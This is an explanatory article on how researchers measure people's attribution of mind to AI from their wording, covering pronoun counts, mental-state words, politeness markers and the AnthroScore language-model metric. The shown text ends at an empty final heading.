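# Measuring how far people see a mind in AI from the way they talk to it and about it

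## What does it mean to see a mind in an AI, and why look for it in people's own words?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. People do it to pets, cars, storms and gods, and now to artificial intelligence (AI). They thank chatbots, call them "he" or "she", and ask them what they think. Psychologists usually study anthropomorphism with questionnaires. More recently, researchers in psychology and computer science have tried to measure it by counting or scoring the words people use when they write to or about an AI. This method works only to the extent that those words are evidence that people see a mind in the AI.

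Here are three invented examples. A user types to a chatbot, "Please make this cover letter shorter." A member of an online forum writes, "I asked my chatbot about it and she said not to worry." A survey asks people to describe AI in their own words, and someone answers, "AI is like a friend."

All three writers have used language that would suit a person. The "please" may just be how this user begins every request. The forum member's "she" looks more telling, since English also offers "it", but perhaps the chatbot has a woman's name and the pronoun follows the name. The survey respondent openly compares the AI to a human being, but people also say that a good dictionary is like a friend. None of the three has said that the AI knows, wants or feels anything.

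### What people attribute when they attribute a mind

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the language programs behind today's chatbots, defines anthropomorphism broadly. The term covers attributing emotions, intentions, motivations, agency or social capacities to a system, whether or not the system has them. Researchers can therefore measure what users attribute to an AI without first settling which of these capacities the AI has.

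Mind attribution is narrower than anthropomorphism. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, define it as treating an agent as having mental states, such as knowing, wanting, feeling or judging. Someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner has a cute face is anthropomorphising it, but someone who says that it wants to get under the sofa is also attributing a mind to it.

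Until fairly recently, researchers assumed that people perceive mind along a single scale, from less to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested that assumption with 2,399 online surveys, completed by 2,040 people. Each survey presented all 78 pairs of 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In most surveys, the respondent judged which character in each pair was more capable of one thing, such as feeling pain. The surveys covered 18 such capacities. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together.

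The capacities fell into two groups, which Gray and colleagues called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents credited God, for example, with a lot of agency and little experience.

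The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. When respondents chose which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated far more strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which character would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated far more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

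Text scoring should therefore keep "it remembered my deadline" separate from "I think I hurt its feelings". The first sentence credits the AI with agency and the second with experience, and Freire and colleagues warn that crediting a system with agency does not automatically imply that it has experience. In the 2007 results, however, experience alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for another 8, so a single scale would have described most of the differences between the characters. The study also covered only 13 characters, of which one was a robot and none was a program that could hold a conversation. Because the surveys asked for comparisons, they show where the robot ranked relative to the frog and the dog, but not how many respondents thought it had a mind at all.

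### Why people see minds in things

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) give the most widely cited account of when people anthropomorphise. They name three psychological causes, each of which can vary in strength from person to person and from moment to moment.

One factor is what people know about humans. People can't see another being's inner workings, so they reason about them from what they know best, themselves and other people. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, describes this as the same kind of inference people make about one another. Anything that brings humans to mind makes the inference more likely. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples.

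Language may be a stronger cue than either. For most of history only people produced open-ended, responsive language, and Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people therefore assume, as a rule of thumb, that fluent language comes from a mind. This rule was already failing in the 1960s, when users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA with understanding and empathy, although it replied by simple pattern matching. Researchers still call this kind of mistake the ELIZA effect.

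The second cause is the wish to understand and predict. When a chatbot answers a question differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, the user wants an explanation. "It changed its mind" is an easy one, and few users could offer a technical alternative.

The remaining cause is the wish for company. People who lack social contact have more reason to find it in things, so the theory predicts that lonely users will see more of a mind in a chatbot than users with plenty of friends. Researchers can use predictions like this one to test a measure built from text. If the theory is right and the measure works, lonelier people should score higher on average.

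### Social behaviour without belief

Experiments with much simpler machines show the main difficulty for such measures. In the 1990s the psychologist Clifford Nass and colleagues asked experienced computer users to take a lesson from a computer and then a test. The computer then evaluated the participant's performance and praised its own. Afterwards the participants rated the computer by answering 21 questions. A third answered on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it significantly higher, much as people are kinder about a colleague's talk when the colleague asks. Yet they insisted that they had not been polite to a computer.

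Researchers call this line of work "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises its other findings, including that users brought gendered expectations to computers with gender cues and favoured computers on their own team. They did so even while explicitly denying that computers warranted social treatment.

Nass and Moon, who reviewed the experiments in 2000, concluded that people apply overlearned social habits, such as politeness and reciprocity, without thinking. They argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, but Yan and colleagues point out that they meant a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. Freire and colleagues, by contrast, use the word for treating a system as if it had such characteristics. A user who types "please" from habit may therefore count as anthropomorphising under the newer definition but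 not the older one. Some of the disagreement in this field is only about the word, but how often social wording comes with a belief in a mind is a factual question.

Expressed attribution is mind attribution that shows in a person's wording, whether or not the person believes it. Held attribution is what the person believes about the AI's mind. Text gives direct evidence only of expressed attribution, so conclusions about held attribution need a further argument.

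How people treat a thing may not match what they believe about its mind. Theriault and Young (2014) discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means making sense of a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A person can take this stance toward a car and think of it as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that a mind may require a brain. Conversely, a user who is convinced that a chatbot is conscious may still send it only curt instructions.

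Held attribution may not be a simple yes or no either. *Imagining Others' Minds*, a study of children's role play, distinguishes perceiving an object in mental terms from explicitly ascribing mental states to it. Epley, quoted in the Chicago Booth article, takes a brain-imaging result to mean that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor", because the active regions were those people use to think about other people's minds. But *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) concludes that people may consciously treat irony attributed to an AI as intentional while their brains register its artificial origin. Neither result shows what a person would say on reflection, but they make it doubtful that everyone has a settled belief for a researcher to measure.

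It is also unclear how far the older experiments apply to chatbots. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used an experiment on text-based conversation to challenge the view that people interact with computers as they do with other people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could.

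If Heyselaar is right, politeness to chatbots should fade as they become ordinary, and this could happen without anyone changing their view of whether chatbots have minds. A researcher who saw "please" become rarer over several years could easily conclude, wrongly, that people had come to see less of a mind in chatbots. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness also fades within a single conversation, and faster with an AI than with another person. If so, a count of polite words depends partly on whether the researcher looks at the first message or the twentieth.

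### Writing to an AI, writing about it, and answering a researcher

The circumstances in which people write also affect their words. The cover-letter request and the forum post are spontaneous text, which people write for their own purposes. The survey answer is elicited text, written at a researcher's request.

When people write spontaneously to an AI, the form of a conversation leads them to use a good deal of social wording. They say "you", ask questions, greet the AI and thank it. They have little reason to call it "she", since they are talking to it. These messages show how people behave toward an AI, so the problem raised by Nass and Moon applies most strongly to this kind of text.

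When people write spontaneously about an AI, they describe it to other people. Their pronouns and verbs become informative, though grammar limits the choice of verbs. In Freire and colleagues' example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" makes the chatbot a speaker, whatever the writer thinks of it. Forum members also write for an audience, and they joke, exaggerate and pick up each other's phrases.

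With elicited text, researchers can ask everyone the same question, choose who answers, and record each respondent's age or experience with AI. But the question makes people think about something they might never have considered. A respondent who writes "AI is like a friend" may have held that view for months, or may have just thought of the phrase to answer the question.

### Why not simply ask?

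Many researchers ask people directly whether they see a mind in AI, but the question can influence the answer. "Do you try to be polite to your chatbot?" implies that one could be rude to a chatbot. People who have never wondered whether a chatbot can feel pain will still tick a box if a survey asks them about it. Others may play down their impression of a mind because they suspect that answering "yes" would make them look foolish.

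Participants in the politeness experiment gave different ratings depending on which machine asked the questions, so a survey that a chatbot conducts about itself could produce flattering answers. And if people apply social habits without noticing, as Nass and Moon hold, they cannot report those habits accurately, even when they answer honestly.

An unobtrusive measure, one that people do not notice, is therefore appealing. Chat messages and forum posts exist before any researcher takes an interest in them. They are numerous and usually dated, so a researcher can follow the same population, or even the same person, over months. But the researcher cannot control who writes or what they write about, and has to infer from their wording what he or she could ask outright in a questionnaire.

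### What a measure has to get right

Any such measure has to be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. With text, the usual check is whether two people who label the same messages independently choose the same labels. In Yan and colleagues' study, two trained coders marked whether users in simulated conversations had treated the assistant as having a mind. Their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high, but it is based on 30 messages, of which only six or seven treated the assistant as having a mind.

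A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. It can be reliable without being valid, like a scale that always shows five kilograms too much. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence of validity.

Convergent validity is agreement between two measures of the same thing, as when a home blood-pressure monitor gives roughly the same reading as the doctor's. For mind attribution, the obvious measure to compare with a text score is a questionnaire, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret. Either measure might be poor, or both might be sound and the person might write to the chatbot as if it had a mind while believing that it has none.

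A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't pick up things it isn't meant to measure. A spelling test lacks it if the teacher gives higher marks for neat handwriting. A text score could lack it too if it rose with politeness or with message length, since a longer message has more room for a phrase like "what do you think?".

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome it should be related to. For example, people who do well on a good driving test should later have fewer accidents. For a measure of how far people see a mind in AI, the outcomes of most interest are whether people trust the system and whether they act on its output when it is wrong. A correlation with these outcomes would need careful interpretation, because people who use a chatbot all day may talk to it more familiarly and depend on it more, whatever they believe about its mind.

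## Which words and phrases are taken as signs of seeing a mind?

A linguistic marker is a word or phrase that researchers take as a sign of mind attribution. A few markers, such as "it feels sad", explicitly attribute a mental state to an AI. With most others, researchers have to infer the attribution. If a user asks a chatbot "what do you think?", researchers may conclude that the user believes the chatbot can think, but the user may not believe this. Many of these markers predate ChatGPT and come from studies of how people wrote or talked about robot dogs, smart speakers and service robots.

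### What owners wrote about a robot dog

AIBO was a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999. *Hardware companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analysed 6,438 spontaneous postings about it from online discussion forums. The postings came from three forums, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids' best friend* (2002). *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that 182 owners wrote the postings, an average of about 35 each.

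Friedman and colleagues sorted the postings by meaning rather than by fixed words. The figure was 75 per cent for talk of AIBO as technology, 60 per cent for mental states, such as intentions and feelings, and 59 per cent for social rapport, such as talking to the robot or treating it as one of the family. It was 49 per cent for life-like features, such as having eyes. Since 75 and 60 add up to 135, at least 35 per cent must have described AIBO both as technology and as having mental states.

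Few owners gave AIBO moral standing by writing that it deserved respect, had rights or could be held accountable for what it did. The postings don't show whether the owners were partly playing when they wrote about AIBO's feelings, or meant it but thought those feelings had no moral consequence, as some people think about insects' feelings.

These people had also bought a robot dog and joined a forum about it, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. Some wording that suits an animal is simply practical. For example, AIBO had parts shaped like ears, and an owner with a broken one had no better word for it than "ear".

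### He, she or it

A program can count pronouns in thousands of texts, which is easier than working out what the writers mean. Researchers who use pronouns as a marker assume that a writer who calls a device "she" groups it with people, and that one who calls it "it" groups it with objects. The marker applies to text about an AI, whether spontaneous or elicited.

In 2017 Purington and colleagues applied this idea to customer reviews of the Amazon Echo, the loudspeaker that houses the voice assistant Alexa. They coded a small number of reviews by hand. *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"* (Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar, 2019) reports that they counted a review as personifying the device if it used "Alexa", "she" or "her". Personal pronouns were about as common as "it". Reviewers who lived with others were more likely to personify Alexa, and so were those who described more sociable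 exchanges with it.

The result for shared homes counts slightly against the theory that people see minds in things because they want company, if living alone is a sign of loneliness. But the result may be partly due to the definition, which counts use of the name "Alexa". That is both the product's name and its wake word, so a reviewer may use it without seeing a mind in the device.

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) made a much larger count in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, using 39,123 English reviews and forum posts about the voice assistants Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. They used a program called a co-reference resolver to work out which pronouns referred to each assistant. On Reddit, "she" and "her" made up 75 per cent of the pronouns for Alexa and 81 per cent of those for Siri, but only 11 per cent of those for Google Assistant, the one product without a human-sounding name.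 These are shares of pronouns, not of people, so someone who writes "she" ten times counts ten times as much as someone who writes it once.

Pronoun use also varied by site, at least for Google Assistant. "He" and "she" together made up about 43 per cent of the pronouns used for it in reviews on Google Play, Google's app store, but about 15 per cent on Reddit. For Alexa, the share of "she" and "her" was between 70 and 77 per cent on all three sites. A researcher who looked only at Reddit would have thought that people rarely personified Google Assistant.

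Some quotations in the study support the assumption behind the count. One Amazon reviewer defended calling Alexa "her" "because she is more than just a device". But a Reddit user who called Siri "it" recalled that Siri used to listen and "didn't get easily confused". A pronoun count would classify this post as treating Siri as an object, although the user credited Siri with something like a state of mind.

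Abercrombie and colleagues also measured how emotionally people wrote about the assistants on Reddit, assuming that people use warmer language for something they relate to as human. On a scale of emotional tone, posts about Alexa scored 60, those about Google Assistant 55 and those about Siri 42. Siri ranked first of the three on female pronouns, so the two cannot both be good measures of how far people personify an assistant. Tone looks like the weaker one, since people also write more warmly about products that work well.

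Even an accurate count of how often people call an AI "she" does not fully show how far they see a mind in it. Pradhan and colleagues say it is unclear how far people who call Alexa "she" see it as filling a social role in their lives. People can choose a pronoun because of a product's voice or name, and in languages that give every noun a gender, a researcher may learn nothing from the pronoun.

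### Names and relationship words

A name the owner chose, such as Doris for a robot vacuum cleaner, is better evidence of seeing a mind than a name the manufacturer gave, because the owner didn't have to choose one. But people also name boats and hurricanes, usually without thinking they have minds.

Relationship words go further, because they give the AI a role that a person or an animal would normally fill. Pradhan and colleagues cite Amazon reviews that called Alexa a "bff", a "new best friend" and "someone to talk to". Querci and Monsurrò's *Is it only about Partners and Servants?* (2021), a closer reading of 85 Amazon Echo reviews, identifies three positive roles: partner, servant and affectionate caregiver.

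These roles imply different things about a mind. An affectionate caregiver has feelings for the person in its care, which requires what mind-perception researchers call experience, whereas a servant needs only the agency to understand orders and carry them out. A researcher who groups all relationship words together loses that difference. Some of the words are also now ordinary product vocabulary. "Assistant" once meant a person, but few users who call Siri an assistant are likely to be thinking of one.

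People also do not settle on one role. Pradhan and colleagues put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before. The researchers interviewed them four times, phoned them daily for a short diary entry and kept logs of what they said to the device. The participants moved between treating Alexa as "object-like" and as "human-like", depending on how responsive the device had just been, how much they wanted company, where in the house it stood and whether they were using it at the time. With only seven participants, the study cannot show how common such shifts are, but it suggests that a single remark such as "she's my friend" may reflect how someone felt at that moment more than a settled opinion.

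### Mental-state words and a dictionary to count them

The most direct markers are verbs such as "know", "want", "remember" and "feel", and adjectives such as "sad" or "confused", when the AI is the subject. The researcher has little to infer because the writer has named the mental state. These words appear in all kinds of text, though people more often write "it got confused" to each other than "you are confused" to the chatbot.

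A mental word is stronger evidence of seeing a mind when the writer could have used a plain alternative, because the word is then a choice. For an experiment on how people read about AI, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, prepared two versions of the same articles. One version says of large AI models that nobody fully understands "how they think", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a pictured conversation between a person and a chatbot. Text elicited this way is easier to compare because everyone describes the same events and has the same choices of wording.

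In *Language as a window into mind perception*, Schweitzer and Waytz (2021) measured mental-state language with their Mind Perception Dictionary, a list of words about mind, agency and experience. A text's score depends on how many of those words it contains. They used mental-state language to distinguish body from mind, humans from nonhumans, and the self from other people.

The contrast between humans and nonhumans is the most useful of these for research on AI. If people use more mental-state words for humans than for objects, a researcher can ask where texts about chatbots fall between the two. This works for comparing large groups of texts, where the oddities of single sentences tend to average out, but a word list that separates two large groups well may still be a poor guide to what a person meant by a single message.

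A plain count of mental-state words would rank the following three sentences almost in reverse order of how far they suggest that the writer sees a mind in the AI. "I feel I know what I want, but it is only a program" has a high proportion of mental-state words, three out of 13, but all three describe the writer. In "It doesn't feel anything", the writer uses a mental-state word to deny that the AI has that state. "She's my best friend" contains no mental-state words.

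Confusion over whose mind a word refers to is especially serious in messages to a chatbot, because users talk about themselves so much. When Yan and colleagues had language models play users, nearly every message the models wrote mentioned the user's own mental states. Counting mental-state words in such messages would largely measure how much users say about themselves. Yan and colleagues tested word lists against their own labels and concluded that the lists were too coarse. Their main criticism of existing text measures is that none records who attributes a mind to whom.

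*What is (and was) a person?* (Ash et al., 2023) uses word embeddings to get around part of this problem. An embedding gives each word a position in a many-dimensional space, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. Ash et al. found one direction for agency (planning, deciding) and another for experience (feeling, hungering), which let them score a large set of entities by where the language about them falls along each direction. The writer's own feelings matter less because the scores describe the entities. But the method needs a large archive, so it can show how people wrote about robots in a given period or newspaper but is of little use for a single user with forty messages.

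### "You", "hello" and "please"

Researchers who count social wording in messages to an AI infer from it that users treat the AI as a partner in the conversation, and so perhaps as someone who can understand. This inference is very weak for "you", because it is hard to ask a chatbot for something in a full English question without using the word ("can you shorten this?"). A user who types "shorten this" instead may still see a mind in the chatbot.

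Users can at least choose whether to say "hello", "thanks" and "please". In a diary study by Lopatovska and Williams, summarised by Abercrombie and colleagues, seven of 19 participants reported personifying behaviour towards Alexa, such as politeness. But Lopatovska and Williams classed the "please" and "thank you" as "mindless" responses, as Nass and Moon had done for politeness to computers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) reports such cues in 22.5 per cent of users' messages to ChatGPT, though any such figure depends on what researchers agree to count.

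Fischer argues in *Tracking Anthropomorphizing Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) that researchers usually rely on a single reaction, such as whether a person keeps a robot's secret, or on a questionnaire afterwards, and that neither can show how people's behaviour changes during an encounter. Fischer proposes going through the encounter moment by moment and marking each response to the robot as anthropomorphising or not.

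*Reconfiguring HRI by Putting Interaction back into Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Fischer, 2022) describes a robot that offered glasses of water to people in a concert hall lobby. Two hidden operators controlled it, one moving it and the other choosing its sentences from a prepared set. The team recorded about 200 encounters, averaging three people each, and Fischer examines one encounter closely.

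In one interaction Fischer describes, a woman takes a glass from a robot. The robot says "cheers", and she answers "cheers" and lifts her glass a little, though the robot has no arms or glass. But she waits a few seconds before drinking, whereas people normally drink right after a toast. Then, still facing the robot, she talks about it to her two companions in Danish, although it has been speaking English. This would be rude in front of a person. Fischer calls her anthropomorphising response incomplete and fleeting.

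A transcript would record her "cheers" as a clear social marker but would not show that she held off drinking. She was also repeating what she had just heard, so the word might be better evidence of good manners than of anything she thought about the robot. Fischer's analysis covers one encounter in detail and doesn't show how typical the woman was.

The two men with her barely engaged with the robot. One walked around it, reported that it carried water and began to film it. Neither man filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and everyone who did was positive about the robot. Chat logs have the same gap, as they contain nothing from people who tried a chatbot once and found the idea of talking to it silly.

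### Asking for its view and telling it secrets

Yan and colleagues count asking a chatbot "What do you think?" as treating it as having a mind. Taken literally, the question asks for the AI's opinion, which it can give only if it has one. "What is the capital of Peru?" asks only for information and would suit a search engine just as well. In Yan and colleagues' simulated conversations, requests for the assistant's view or judgement were a common way of attributing a mind to it.

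The boundary is hard to draw, however. "Which of these titles is better?" and "Which do you prefer?" ask for nearly the same thing, but only the second implies a preference. A user in a hurry might type either and would probably be content with the same reply. Yan and colleagues therefore also report their results without the requests for a view, so that readers can see how much the results depend on those requests.

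Confiding is another of their markers, with the example "I haven't told anyone this". The idea is that people share secrets with someone who can understand them, or who might at least form an opinion of them. But the example is ambiguous. The user may feel they are finally telling someone, or may find it possible to say only because they don't see the chatbot as someone.

People confided in ELIZA, a pattern-matching program from the 1960s, even though it could not understand what they told it. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, writes that its users "did not care if their life narratives were really understood", because telling the story was meaningful enough on its own. If Turkle is right, confiding in a chatbot can be like writing in a diary, and researchers who count it as mind attribution will sometimes include people who were not looking for a listener.

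### Praise, blame and apology

"Good job" implies little about the mind of whoever receives it, since people say it to dogs and occasionally to cars. Blame usually implies more. "You lied to me" implies that the AI knew the truth and chose to hide it, while "you got it wrong" could be said of a calculator. An apology, such as "sorry I snapped at you", implies that the AI can be wronged. Users write all of these to AIs, and they also often blame AIs when writing about them.

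Blaming something can mean only that it caused the problem. People blame the weather for a late train without thinking that the weather meant any harm. In one scenario from an experiment by Hou and colleagues, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants had to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible. Someone who puts the AI first may mean that it should have known better, or only that it caused the error.

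Bad behaviour may also prompt more mental language than good behaviour. Harris (2020) reports that people anthropomorphised nonhuman agents more when explaining harmful behaviour than when explaining helpful behaviour, but that the pattern reversed when they predicted behaviour. If this holds for chatbots, a forum full of complaints will show more mind attribution than a forum full of tips, even if the members of both view AI the same way.

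### Explaining by reasons or by causes

When people explain why an AI did something, they can give its reasons ("it wanted to be helpful") or a cause ("it was trained to agree with people"). Only people who give reasons are treating the AI as acting on desires or beliefs. These explanations appear mostly in text about an AI, and researchers can easily elicit them by asking "why did it do that?".

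Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* summarises a detailed scheme that the psychologist Bertram Malle developed for explanations of human behaviour. A coder first decides whether an explanation gives a reason or some kind of cause. If it gives a reason, the coder notes whether this is a belief or a desire. The coder then checks whether the wording includes a mental-state verb, as in "The robot turned back because it thought the road was closed". Without "it thought", the sentence has no such verb, but the closed road can still be the robot's reason only if the robot somehow knew about it.

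Any dictionary can miss sentences of this second type, since they can attribute a belief without containing a mental-state word. In 2019 de Graaf and Malle looked for such signs in talk about robots, using a fine-grained qualitative analysis of people's verbal explanations. Thellman and de Graaf cite the study as evidence that people spontaneously explain robot behaviour with the same psychological tools they use for human behaviour.

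Thellman and de Graaf also report their own online experiment, in which 155 participants watched a video of a person trying to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper. While Pepper looked the other way, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to a red one. Nineteen per cent of the participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. This explanation credits the robot with a belief about another mind, although Thellman and de Graaf point out that the robot arguably has no working grasp of other minds. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task, so at least in this experiment, people's explanations were connected with how they acted.

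A causal explanation suggests that the speaker does not see a mind, but it is weaker evidence than an explanation that gives reasons. People also use causes to explain unintentional human behaviour, as in "she slipped because the floor was wet", without implying that the person has no mind. "It was trained to" suggests a mechanical view of the AI only if the speaker would have given reasons had a person done the same thing.

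Giving a reason also doesn't establish what the speaker believes, since the speaker may only be taking Dennett's intentional stance. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think a robot's mind exists.

### How directly each marker asserts a mental state

One way to compare the markers is to add "but it has no mind" and check for a contradiction. "It feels sad, but it has no mind" is a contradiction if the speaker means it literally. "She's on the kitchen shelf, but she has no mind" is odd when said of an Amazon Echo, but it is consistent. The easier it is to add the denial, the less the marker alone commits the speaker to the claim that the AI has a mind.

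The ranking below follows this test, but it is a matter of judgement, particularly in the middle. It covers only the attribution of mind that people express. The table leaves out "it" and causal explanations because researchers take them as signs that a person does not see a mind.

| Rank | Marker | Example | What the wording conveys | Where it mostly appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental-state verb or adjective | "It feels sad." | States that the AI has a mental state | Text about an AI, elicited text |
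| 2 | Reason with a mental-state verb | "It agreed because it wanted to please me." | States a mental state in order to explain an act | Text about an AI, elicited text |
| 3 | Question asking for the AI's view | "What do you think?" | Presupposes that the AI has a view | Text to an AI |
| 4 | Blame for a deliberate act | "You lied to me." | Implies knowledge and intention | Text to or about an AI |
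| 5 | Reason without a mental-state verb | "It turned back because the road was closed." | Implies that the AI knew something | Text about an AI, elicited text |
| 6 | Apology | "Sorry I snapped at you." | Implies that one can wrong the AI | Text to an AI |
| 7 | Confiding | "I haven't told anyone this." | Suggests a listener who understands | Text to an AI |
| 8 | Relationship word | "Alexa is my best friend." | Gives the AI a role that people usually fill | Text about an AI, elicited text |
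| 9 | Personal pronoun | "She's on the kitchen shelf." | Classes the AI with people or animals | Text about an AI, elicited text |
| 10 | Name | "Doris needs charging." | Singles the AI out as an individual | Text to or about an AI |
| 11 | Praise, greeting, thanks or "please" | "Thanks, good job." | Follows a social custom | Text to an AI |
| 12 | "You" | "Can you shorten this?" | Addresses the AI | Text to an AI |

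## How can a program score how human a sentence makes an AI sound?

A program that counts markers finds only the ones on its list. If the list contains "feel", "want" and "know", the program finds "it feels sad" but misses "the chatbot sulked all afternoon". *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that needs no such list. Like a pronoun count, the score relies on the contrast between "he" or "she" and "it", but the writer doesn't have to use a pronoun. The program works out which pronoun would best fit where the writer mentioned the AI.

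### Guessing a hidden word

The guesses come from a masked language model. To train one, engineers hide words in a very large collection of text and have the program predict them from the words on both sides. Given "The ____ barked at the postman", the trained model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and "dog" ranks near the top. The models behind chatbots are similar, but they predict each word only from the words before it. Cheng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a masked model that predates ChatGPT and is very small by today's standards.

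The researcher first lists the terms that refer to the AI, such as "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". The program finds each sentence that contains one and replaces the whole mention with a blank. It then adds up the probabilities that the model gives to human pronouns in the blank (he, she, him, her), and does the same for non-human ones (it, its). The score, A, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two totals:

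A = ln( P(he, she, him, her) / P(it, its) )

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun fit equally well. A score above 0 means the human pronouns fit better, and each extra point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The score for a longer text is the average of its sentences' scores.

To take an example with illustrative probabilities, a user might write, "The chatbot comforted me after the interview." For "____ comforted me after the interview", the model gives the human pronouns a probability of 0.06 and the non-human ones 0.02. The ratio is 3, so A = 1.10. The user also writes, "I installed the chatbot on my phone." The probabilities are now 0.01 and 0.20, so the ratio is 0.05 and A = -3.00. The two scores average -0.95. The rest of the probability belongs to other words, such as "nurse" or "software", and does not count toward the score.

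Averaging scores can hide the sentence a researcher is looking for. If this user wrote one sentence like the first and 19 like the second, the average would be -2.80, close to the -3.00 of someone who wrote only about installing things.

### How well the scores match people's judgements

As a first check, Cheng and colleagues scored sentences about researchers, patients and other people. These came out much higher than sentences about software, as they should.

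The main test used 400 sentences, mostly from academic prose, with the mention of the technology hidden. Two members of the team, who could not see the scores, marked whether each sentence implied that the hidden thing could feel, act on its surroundings, or think and hold beliefs. A sentence counted as anthropomorphic if it implied any one of these, even just the ability to act, so the test is broader than mind attribution.

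The two annotators at first agreed only moderately on the 300 randomly sampled sentences, with a kappa of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. They discussed their disagreements, labelled the sentences again and reached 0.87. The 0.87 shows that two colleagues can settle on common rules, but the 0.40 is probably a better guide to how similarly two strangers would read the sentences. The other 100 sentences included more extreme scores, and the annotators agreed well on those from the start.

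Cheng and colleagues then split each set at its average score and used a chi-square test, which compares the counts in a table with those expected by chance. Sentences that the annotators had marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average, with a chi-square of 17.98 in the random set and 11.26 in the other. Chi-square also grows with the number of sentences, so it doesn't show by itself how strong the association is. The equivalent correlations are roughly 0.24 and 0.34, which is a real but modest association.

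The average score in the random set was -3.28, which means that the model gave "it" about 27 times the probability of the human pronouns. A sentence could therefore count as high-scoring even if "it" was still much more likely. The test supports using AnthroScore to compare sentences or groups of texts, but it doesn't support treating zero as the point where anthropomorphism begins.

Cheng and colleagues also compared sentences scoring above 1 with those scoring below -1, using LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. As one would expect, emotional words were more common in the high-scoring sentences, but words in the "cognition" category were, surprisingly, more common in the low-scoring ones. They attribute the second result to function words such as "but", "not" and "if", which LIWC includes in that category, and to the causal claims common in scientific writing.

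That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team also looked at 14 verbs of thinking and feeling separately, and only "understand" was significantly more common in high-scoring sentences. "Know", "assume" and "mean" were more common in low-scoring ones, perhaps because the person knowing or assuming was usually the researcher, as in "we assume that the model is linear". Whatever the reason, a score that rises with "understand" and falls with "know" may be a poor measure of mind attribution in particular.

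### From research papers to TikTok

Cheng and colleagues built AnthroScore to study how researchers and journalists write about technology. They applied it to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and about 55,000 in computational linguistics, and to the headlines of nearly 14,000 news articles that cited the computer science and statistics papers. Scores in both collections of papers rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Headlines scored higher than abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly.

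Researchers have since applied the score to less formal writing, including users' descriptions of a chatbot and the metaphors people choose for AI. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it on 21,773 items about language models and health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The items were news articles, research press releases, Reddit posts, and transcripts of YouTube and TikTok videos.

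Most scores were below zero on all five channels, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the discussions had no apparent tendency to anthropomorphise. That conclusion relies too heavily on zero as a cutoff, since ordinary academic sentences averaged -3.28. The differences between channels are more informative. Scores varied more on TikTok and Reddit than on the other channels, and some items there, with phrases such as "my chatbot cares about me", scored near or above 2.

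Differences in length may explain part of that wider spread. Each item's score is an average over the sentences that mention the AI, and an average over a few sentences varies more than one over many. The median TikTok transcript had 228 words and the median Reddit post 297, against 898 for news articles and 3,228 for YouTube. Even if people on every channel wrote the same way, the shorter items would probably show more extreme scores.

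Another high-scoring example is "he fell in love with and married his AI bot". The writer is reporting what somebody else did, and AnthroScore cannot distinguish whether the writer is touched, amused or appalled.

### A score for what readers might infer

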